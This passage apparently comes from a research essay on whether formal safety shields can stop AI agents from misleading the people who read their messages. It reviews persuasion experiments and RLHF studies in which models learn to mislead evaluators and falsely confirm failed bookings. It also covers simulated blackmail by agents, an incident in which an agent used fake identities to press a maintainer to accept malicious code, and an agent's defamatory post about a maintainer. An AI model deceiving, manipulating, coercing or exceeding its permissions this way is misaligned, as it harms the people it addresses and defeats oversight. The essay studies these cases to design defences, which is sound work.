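The model changed opinions about the funds far more than it changed what people did with their own bonus. It did worst on health. Participants also found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic, and the cards were unusually persuasive there. The cards were one-sided, so the experiment measures what the AI added to ordinary slanted material.

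The comparison between the two AI groups is more useful for anyone who wants to filter messages. In the policy experiments, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet people in the two groups changed their opinions and actions at statistically indistinguishable rates. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change, although this is only a correlation. A filter that removed every recognizable manipulative phrase would have intervened much more often in the group where the model was told to manipulate, with little reason to expect a difference in outcomes.

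This doesn't always hold, since the explicit instructions did make a difference for supplements and for one of the measures on funds. One could also reasonably object that the second group experienced persuasion, not manipulation. But the model concealed its goal from both groups, and both groups' money went to the same place.

### Do readers notice?

If readers usually noticed when a message was steering them, they could protect themselves and a shield would matter less. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book to receive after the study. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people with no outside influence would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

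| How participants found their book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

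(The last column is an average score for accuracy, on which people who reported no bias score zero.)

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and hiding the intent reduced that to 14.6%. Warnings and labels helped people identify the promoted books, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

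The chatbots rarely invented anything. They described sponsored books at length, but attached caveats to the others or summed them up in a flat sentence. Most of their influence came from emphasis and omission, as with the email about the four passed tests.

The harm here was probably slight. The sponsored books were chosen at random from the same close matches to each person's request, and participants in every group were about equally likely to prefer their book to a $1 payment. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs, but most of those who had wanted their book still did.

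Other evidence on awareness is consistent with this. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a 2025 experiment on financial and emotional decisions, 76% to 87% of participants found the manipulative agents helpful. Without being prompted, 13% to 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the financial tasks, but fewer than 10% did in the emotional ones. In the debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

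Raising awareness may not be the right goal for warnings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on warnings about manipulative design in AI conversations. None of the warnings made participants measurably more aware of the manipulation, but one kind, shown at the moment it was needed, reduced how often they went along with it. This is encouraging, though the experiment had only about 150 participants.

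### What the averages leave out

An average effect of 13 points could mean that every reader moved by 13 points, or that one in five moved by 65 and the rest didn't move at all. The experiments can't fully distinguish these cases, but they can compare groups. In the 2025 political study, the most persuasive combination of methods would have moved participants by an estimated 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between India and the other two countries on most of their outcomes. In *AI Watchdog*, people who trusted AI more complied more often and noticed less, though both correlations were modest. A company's most trusting accountant may therefore respond very differently from the average participant.

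In the 2025 political study, giving models information about a participant's views and background so they could tailor their messages increased their effect by only 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). We can't infer much from this about how well an agent that has read a colleague's inbox for a year could tailor its messages.

Repeated contact is harder to study, and the evidence is thinner. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed the news with an AI over a month. Their agreement with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5% on the study's measure, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. The rise could reflect growing reliance on the AI or a reasonable response to an adviser that was often right. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), American adults had twelve conversations about personal problems over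 three weeks, some of them with an AI that tended to flatter and agree with them. This AI gradually made interactions with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying, though no single reply would have been an obvious one to block.

The number of readers matters too. In the donation experiment, no conversation could move more than £1. If an agent got the same result across 100,000 conversations, it would raise about £21,000. A human sales force that size would include people who argued badly or for something else. Copies of one model are likely to push everyone in the same direction, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

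### Are the effects real outside the laboratory?

This evidence has several limits. The effects mostly disappear within months. The participants were paid to take part, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes discussing rail policy with a chatbot. They risked only a pound, a signature or a free book. Some may have guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

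The weakest of these objections is that participants may only have wanted to please the researchers. That would not require them to give away their own money. It is also unlikely to explain why a small part of the sample's average shift remained after ten months, which suggests that some people still held a changed opinion. In the 2025 political study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements that lasted two weeks, but it adds little weight because only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

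The fading of a message's effect matters a great deal for elections, where people vote weeks after they hear an argument. It matters much less for the accountant, who pays the invoice the same afternoon, so changing her mind later doesn't help the company.

The objection that participants were paid and attentive is also much weaker in an office, because an employee reading her email is usually both. The agent doesn't have to win her attention, since reading its reports is part of her job.

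The concern about artificial settings is more serious. None of these experiments tried to get an accountant to send money to a criminal, and ethics committees would rightly object to one that caused real losses. People may be more careful with €100,000 than with £1, and they may have colleagues to ask and procedures to follow. On the other hand, participants in the debating experiments were talking to strangers, and a manager may be more trusting of an agent that has given them accurate reports for six months. The sceptic is right that the experiments' numbers don't carry over to such cases, but those numbers could be too low as well as too high.

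### What a shield designer can infer about one message

Political opinions are hard to change in one respect. People have usually heard arguments about immigration or taxes before, so they weigh a new message against what they already believe. The release manager has no other source of evidence, and if she trusts the agent, its three words move her belief by 46 points. A designer who assumed that a short message typically moves belief by 7 points would badly underestimate the effect of that email.

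The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a particular message caused a particular action. In the petition row of the Google DeepMind table, about 40% of people signed after talking to the model that was told to manipulate, and about 34% signed after reading the cards. If the model put off nobody who would have signed after reading the cards, roughly one in six of the people who signed after talking to it did so because of the model. The same calculation gives nearly two in three for the openly persuasive book chatbot compared with the search page. But nobody could tell from the record of a single conversation whether that person was one of them.

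A designer can't safely assume that the reader is a reliable last check, that a label will make her one, or that a message without false statements or obvious pressure will have little effect. How much an agent writes, how quickly, and to how many people do seem to matter, and a shield can measure all three exactly. But the AI that was slowed to human speed still persuaded as well as a coached champion debater.

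Finally, an effect can be too small for an experiment to detect but still matter to a company. Suppose a misleading email raises the chance that an accountant wrongly pays €100,000 from 1% to 2%. Each such email adds €1,000 to the company's expected loss. Researchers would need about 2,300 accountants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

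## Do AI agents mislead or pressure people without being told to?

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade somebody. A company gives its release-testing agent no such instruction and may expect it simply to report what it found. The evidence on whether that expectation is safe comes from training experiments, simulated workplaces, and two incidents in 2026 in which agents pressured people who maintain public software.

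### Rewarded for looking right

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The developers want correct answers, but the procedure rewards answers that look correct to a rater.

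*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged the outputs without being told whether the model had been through RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the reading questions, with three minutes per answer and the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

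| Task, and where the reward came from | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings from a public chatbot-comparison site | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

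RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and, though partly wrong, passed every test the students thought of.

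One objection to the programming result is that Wen and colleagues based the reward only on the two easiest tests, so the training gave the model no reason to handle harder cases. They chose this reward because the students worked similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as those verdicts agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). It was therefore a realistic stand-in for a hurried reviewer, though a reviewer with more time might have found the bugs.

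A syntactic check would have found nothing wrong with any of these outputs. For the programs, a good remedy is for a company to run a full set of tests before anyone reads what the model wrote about them. The programming benchmark that Wen and colleagues used averages 34 tests per problem. For the reading task, the nearest equivalent is having several people work without a time limit, which is how the reading benchmark's makers established the right answers.

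### Users who can be won over

Some companies also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model can learn from such feedback. They put a small model that had already had safety training through repeated rounds of conversation, feedback and retraining, with other language models playing the users.

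In one setting, the user wanted to book a flight or something similar, and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the failed call and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

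A shield could stop the false confirmation, because the error is in the trace. A rule could forbid any confirmation unless the booking tool has returned one, or the framework could write the confirmation itself. The remark about the weather is much harder to stop, because it may be true, a helpful travel agent might make it, and the log doesn't show whether the chatbot would have made it after a successful booking.

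In another setting, users told the chatbot about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged them to give in and gave everyone else sound advice. Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations involve these users, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

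The simulated users' reactions are the weakest part of this evidence, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad behaviour. They also concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. But their argument only requires a small share of real users to reward bad advice, and it is easy to believe that people would do so when they want support for something they already plan to do.

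Both experiments date from 2024 and used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Newer work, such as Smyth and colleagues' study of incomplete code reviews and Owen's case study of selective reporting, suggests that the tendency persists. Neither of these newer studies shows that training on human approval caused the misleading reports, but both found them in ordinary work, where the reader has usually asked only for an account of what happened.

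### Threats in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported simulations in which agents sent coercive emails. It called the behaviour *agentic misalignment*, meaning that a model chooses a harmful action by itself and acts like a disloyal employee. According to an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider in the study showed at least some willingness to commit acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. In the blackmail scenario, a model could use blackmail to try to prevent an imminent event. At that time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

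A simulation like this can show that a model will make a threat under some conditions, but not how often agents meet those conditions at work. A threat is also an unusually obvious move when the scenario gives the model an imminent setback and an easy way to blackmail someone. The model may also have treated the situation as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step.

The appendix attributes the harmful acts to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, but a model's written reasoning is only moderate evidence for that. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots a private place to reason, they found some passages consistent with strategic manipulation, but the most noticeable pattern was reasoning distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded. Such passages may be rationalizations that had little to do with why the model acted.

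A blackmail email within a company goes from a permitted sender to a permitted address. A list of banned phrases could catch a crude threat, but it would miss a polite reminder of what the sender knows. Limiting what the agent can read would work better, since an agent that has never seen an executive's private correspondence has much less to threaten him with. The recipients were fictional, so the simulations can't show how a real executive would have responded.

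### Fake identities in a real project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, came across a case with a real recipient. It was running a routine test of hacking skills, in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters their developers use to prevent misuse.

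AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, used that access to try to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Anybody can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a human maintainer has to approve each one. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent messages to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

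Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI also hadn't inserted an instruction against deception, because it didn't think models that had been through alignment training needed one.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which covered seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. It found these actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These figures aren't reliable rates for the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent.

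A check on single actions would have found nothing unusual in this, because people create accounts, propose changes and comment on them every day on GitHub, where the agent was acting. The fake identities made one agent look like several independent people. No single comment reveals that deception, but the trace does, because it shows the same agent creating every account. A limit of one account per agent is boundary-enforceable if account creation passes through the monitored interface, and it would have prevented the false show of support without anyone having to interpret the messages. A short list of permitted sites would have prevented the contact altogether. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind.

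This incident therefore supports the use of formal shields more than most cases in the research literature do. The agent deceived people about who was speaking, which can be checked against a log. The rule about accounts would not have stopped the agent from making a misleading case for its code under one honest name.

The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. Another person who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it believes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people's vigilance. These readers also had advantages that the accountant lacks. They could inspect the code itself, and open-source maintainers expect some proposals from strangers to be bad.

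### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

Five months earlier, an agent had acted against a software maintainer outside any test. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026, an account run by an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up AI agents to work on their own. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners.

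The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It linked to the post in the project's discussion and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026).

How much a human had to do with this is still uncertain. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of February. He said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and he apologized if his "experiment" had harmed Shambaugh, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He described supervising the agent with messages of five to ten words. (His statement as published includes the claim that he "did tell it what to say", in which he presumably left out a "not".)

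In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he notes that the research and long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and that the agent's prose differs markedly from the operator's. The account's public record also shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours into that period. As evidence against this explanation, he notes that nobody can verify an anonymous statement, that no logs are available beyond the activity on GitHub, and that the operator left the agent running for six days after the post.

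These odds seem reasonable, but the 59 hours are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that software was at work but not what the operator had typed into it. Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is harmful whoever starts it. That is right about the harm, but the difference matters a good deal for whether agents do such things unasked, since an ordered attack would show only that the agent was willing to carry it out.

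Even by the operator's account, the agent had some encouragement. The file that defined its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to push back when necessary and to have strong opinions. The only firm rule was a coarsely worded instruction to be decent and keep private information private. The operator said he didn't know when the line about not standing down was added to the file, which the agent could edit.

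A syntactic check would have detected the agent uploading a post to its own website and then commenting with a link. The operator had authorized both actions by telling it to blog often and to respond to comments itself. A rule requiring the operator's approval for any post that names an outside person would have held this one back, since Shambaugh's name is in the title, but it would also have held back every post thanking a named contributor. The operator might well have approved the post without reading it, since he says he usually answered the agent's questions about comments with "you respond, dont ask me".

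The post didn't change Shambaugh's decision. He had already identified its author as an AI agent, and he published his own account to counter it. But about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post and not to his account or the original discussion. The exact share means little, because it is an informal count by the person the post attacked. The pattern makes sense, though, since people who read only the agent's version couldn't tell what it left out.

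### Incentive, imitation, role-play or error?

Researchers and commentators have suggested that an agent might mislead people because training rewarded it for doing so, because it imitates how people write in similar situations, because it is playing a part, or because it has made a mistake. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same message.

Incentive is the explanation with the best experimental support. Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training on exploitable feedback, and the bad behaviour appeared or increased where it earned more reward. The trained model even avoided this behaviour with users who would have penalized it. No such comparison exists for the 2026 incidents. AISI believes that its agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task, which fits an incentive to finish tasks by whatever means work. But AISI observed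 the agent's behaviour and didn't vary its training.

The attack on Shambaugh looks more like imitation. The internet is full of indignant posts about gatekeepers, and a model trained on them can produce another. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* points out that the post contains clichés such as "Let that sink in". But imitation explains a message's style better than its timing or target. This post appeared after Shambaugh rejected a proposal, named him, and reached him through the discussion where he had closed it.

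Role-play could explain much of that. An agent whose instructions tell it that it is a brilliant programmer who never backs down may be acting out that character when someone rejects its code. Mythos 5 may also have been playing a role. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and can't yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

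If role-play is the explanation, changing the agent's role or apparent setting should change its behaviour. Experimenters could test this by giving an agent a milder personality and rejecting its code again. This would be difficult with MJ Rathbun, because the operator switched among models from several companies and it isn't clear which model wrote the post. The explanation also makes little difference to the people who receive the messages. The maintainer in AISI's test had to deal with the same fake supporters whether or not the agent thought they were characters in a game.

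Errors can mislead readers just as effectively. When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh, its article included quotations he had never written. The site admitted that an AI tool had made them up and took the article down. Shambaugh guesses that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and produced plausible quotations instead. There is no sign that the tool gained anything from misleading readers. Error also played some part in AISI's test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

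We can partly distinguish careless mistakes from those caused by incentives by checking how often the mistakes favour the agent. Carelessness should sometimes make an agent's work look worse than it was, while an agent that has learned to please its readers should err mostly in its own favour, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did when their wrong answers became more convincing. A company could check this by comparing each of its agents' reports with the log and counting the mistakes in each direction.

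None of this evidence shows how often agents in ordinary use mislead or pressure people. Nobody knows how many agents have had code rejected and moved on to another task, because those cases don't get written up. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is outside its test. Reports that slightly overstate what an agent did are a less dramatic problem but a better-measured one, and their readers seldom have a maintainer's reasons to be suspicious.

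## Can a shield predict how a reader will respond?

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield contained a model of their water tank, so they could prove that the tank never overflows. For an email, an obvious remedy is to model the reader too. The shield would predict what she might do after reading the agent's email and block the email if the risk of harm were too high.

A model of how readers respond wouldn't refute the argument from identical views, but it could help the shield estimate how much harm a message might do. A company can then set a limit on the estimated harm.

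### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most general version of this proposal, in which AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

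| Part | For the water tank | For an email to the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Limits on the flow in and out each second | What she believes, how she will read the text, whether she checks it, who else sees it, and whether its claims are true |
| Safety specification | The level stays between 0 and 100 litres | A definition of harm to her, the company and others |
| Verifier | An algorithm that solves a game with 602 states | A method for bounding the probability of harm over everything she might do |

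Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot to show how hard the specification is. A rule that it must never give harmful advice requires a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but extracting beliefs from a black-box model is difficult.

An appendix to their paper sketches a definition of harm. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Whether the guilt trip harmed the customer who wanted to cancel her fitness app therefore depends on the default. It did if the default is that she cancels as she asked, but not if the default is that she stays a customer, because she ended up no worse off than that.

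The world model is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model instead list a set of ways each person might behave, and that the verifier check the specification for every one. The tank's shield works this way, using assumed limits on the flow rather than a prediction of it.

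Choosing such a set for the accountant is hard. If it contains everything she could do, the verifier will reject every email, because she could pay a stranger even after reading one about the office party. If it contains only careful behaviour, the verifier will approve an email that passes on a forged notice, because a careful accountant would phone the supplier. A useful set has to change with the email, so somebody must work out which emails might lead her to make a bad payment. The shield was supposed to do that.

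### Three models of one accountant

A company won't have one model of its accountant that it can trust, but it might have several candidates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies what a guard can conclude in that position. Its candidates can be any theories about how the world produces data, which would include models of a reader.

Each theory τ starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability P(τ | D) as data D arrive. Each theory also gives a probability of harm H given x, a proposed action and its context. The guard has to bound the probability of harm under the true theory τ*, which is unknown.

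Suppose the agent wants to email the accountant that a supplier has changed its bank details. The company refuses any email with more than a 1% risk of leading her to pay a fraudster.

| Model of the accountant | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She almost always phones the supplier | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| She phones unless she is busy | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.15% |
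| She trusts the agent and often doesn't phone | 0.1 | 6% | 0.60% |
| Average | | | 0.81% |

A guard that uses the average lets the email through. This is reasonable if the company has many accountants, the weights are right and the aim is to limit total losses. It is riskier if one accountant gets many such emails, because the same model is right about her each time. If that is the third model, the company should expect about six frauds per hundred emails.

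The simplest guard that Bengio and colleagues propose finds the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. It then takes that theory's harm probability, without the weight, as its estimate. Here, the third model has the largest product, so the estimate is 6% and the guard blocks the email. They prove that, with enough data, such an estimate is never too low:

```
P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D),
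where τ̃ maximizes P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D)
```

With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory τ̃ has no more weight than the true theory, but its weight times its harm probability is at least as large. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, that no two candidates are equivalent, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Emails to one person aren't independent, because she remembers the earlier ones. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

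Bengio and colleagues therefore offer another guard that doesn't need independence. It ranks the theories by weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The guard's estimate is the highest harm probability given by any theory on the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true harm probability for any action.

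If the company gave each of its three models a prior of one third and wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The third model then stays on the shortlist, and the guard blocks the email. Setting α to 0.2 would remove the third model, and the guard would let the email through with an estimate of 0.5%. But the theorem would give less than 40% confidence in that estimate.

This caution can make an agent useless. Suppose the three models all gave an ordinary email a risk of 0.01%, but a fourth, with a weight of 0.5%, treated every email as certain to do harm. The average would be about 0.51%, which is acceptable, but the guard that uses the largest product would block everything. Sending one harmless email would refute the fourth model, but the guard would block that too. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems and suggest having a mentor demonstrate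 harmless behaviour. In an office, a supervisor could approve some emails by hand.

They also tested their guards on a game with ten actions of unknown value, in which too high a reward causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to zero, the shortlist guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guard that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the shortlist guard gives up less reward than averaging does for the same level of safety.

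When the theorem is applied to a human reader, its most doubtful assumption is that the list of theories includes the true one. None of the company's three models covers an accountant who goes on holiday and leaves her inbox to a temp. The weights would still settle on whichever model best fits the ordinary emails, and the theorem would not protect the company from the unusual one.

### From drivers to readers

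Models of human behaviour are already useful in transport and robotics. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes how engineers working on aircraft collision avoidance assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack, then look for manoeuvres that are safe against any behaviour within those limits. The limits are believable because physics sets most of them. A driver, for example, cannot brake harder than her tyres allow. No comparable limit applies to what someone might do after reading an email.

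Other shields use probabilities. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot in a factory where other machines are moving. The shield has a probability for each route the other machines might take, and blocks routes that are too risky for the robot. These probabilities depend on where the other machines are, and the robot doesn't change them. A reader's response, however, depends on the message, which a dishonest sender chooses to get a particular response. The paper's model leaves out truly adversarial behaviour.

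Robots that move among people also have to allow for bad predictions. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) points out that a wrong assumption about what a person wants can lead to confident but wrong predictions. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), the robot keeps estimating how much to trust its model of a person and moves more conservatively when her movements don't fit. This works because a pedestrian's movements quickly show that the model was wrong, usually while the robot can still stop, but the accountant may give no sign that anything is wrong until the real supplier asks to be paid.

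Bajcsy and Fisac nevertheless want to extend this approach to conversation. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would have the chatbot tell the child to use a microwave-safe bowl.

They treat the conversation as a game between the AI and an imaginary adversary who controls the human. The adversary can choose any human action within a bound, and the bound depends on z, the AI's internal representation of the conversation so far. This is one way to make the set of possible behaviours change with the message. The value of the game is

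```
V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human policies,
        of the smallest ℓ(zₜ) at any time t ≥ 0
```

where ℓ measures how far the conversation is from a failure and is negative once a failure has happened. If V is at least zero, the AI can avoid failure whatever the human does within the bound. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter can then preserve safety with any chatbot behind it. The conditions are that the human stays within the bound, and that the filter's monitor correctly predicts whether a fallback policy would keep the conversation safe.

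The theorem resembles the one for the tank, but "failure" here means a state in which the AI *assesses* that something may have gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot might not detect the psychological effect of an offensive remark, so the theorem can hold even when the remark hurts the reader. The microwave example is also easy, because everyone agrees on the hazard and better wording removes it. But if the notice about the supplier's bank details is forged, no wording makes it safe to pass on as genuine.

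### Advice to a simulated driver

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) have since built and tested guards of this kind in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They trained a small language model as a guard in a driving simulator, using collisions instead of human labels on text as the training signal. When this guard steered the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for an ideal guard with full access to the simulator's state and 39.5% for GPT-5 without special training and with minimal reasoning.

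In another test, the guard could only give written advice to a driver, played by a second language model. A reluctant version of the driver listened only if the advice seemed particularly urgent. When the guard gave advice only at moments it judged dangerous, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with the ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% with the reluctant one.

This is progress on the problem of readers, because the guard's training took account of what the driver did after reading its text. But the driver was a language model, which Dalrymple and colleagues would class as a black-box simulator, a type they rank just above having no world model. Pandya and colleagues also gave the guard the correct steering action, so it only had to learn how to word the advice, and the reluctant driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. They note that their method needs a simulator with reliable signals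 about outcomes, which many tasks lack, and nobody has one for the accountant.

### Rare harms and changing readers

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argued that predicting an agent's effects on people requires psychological and even sociological models, which are far less successful than models of physics. Language models have since made it easy to simulate a plausible reader, but a shield also has to be right about rare harms, for which data are scarcest.

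In the example with three models, the guard appears to learn quickly. After 25 similar emails without a fraud, the third model's weight would fall from 10% to about 2.4%. The guard that uses the largest product would then switch to the second model's estimate of 0.5% and allow the next email. The shortlist guard would take about 32 emails. But the weights change only when the models disagree about an email, which seldom happens because suppliers seldom change their bank details. A hundred harmless messages about meetings would not change the weights, because all three models predict that such messages are harmless.

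Stricter limits require much more data. A guard that starts with even odds between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 10,000 needs about 3,300 relevant emails without any harm to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. A company could pool data from many accountants, but only if they behave alike.

The data also include only the harms that somebody recorded. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with a theory that predicts *records* of harm. The two fit the data equally well until the recording fails, after which the theory that predicts records fits better, although it is wrong about harm. With a small enough α, the shortlist will probably contain both theories up to that moment, so the guard could treat the first attempt to tamper with the records as a harm and block it. With messages, the recording can fail without tampering, because a deceived reader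 doesn't know there is anything to report. In the 2025 experiment on financial and emotional decisions, most participants found the manipulative agents helpful, so a guard trained on their feedback would have classified those agents as safe.

Readers also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier tests. A shield could have a similar effect on the accountant. Suppose 2% of the notices that the agent passes on are forged, and she phones the supplier about 80% of them, whether forged or not. The risk per email is 0.4%, which is under the limit. Then she hears that a shield now screens the agent's emails, and she phones about only 40%. The risk rises to 1.2%, because the earlier figure depended on her phoning as often as before.

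The designers could include her reaction to the shield in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. That would help if the company records whether she phones, but the company can't observe most of the other ways her trust might change.

Some emails do harm only after several people have passed on their contents. A manager summarizes the agent's report for a director, who mentions it to a customer, who cancels an order. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a property proved for those steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model had a 5% chance of being wrong about each of ten readers, the guaranteed probability would fall to about 60%. A shield can keep this probability high by looking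 only a few steps ahead, but then the guarantee doesn't cover anything that happens later.

### A good reader model also helps a manipulator

Suppose a company overcame all this and built a model that accurately predicts the probability r(m) that the accountant pays after reading message m. The shield would use it to block messages for which r(m) is too high. A fraudster with the same model could search for the message that makes r(m) as high as possible.

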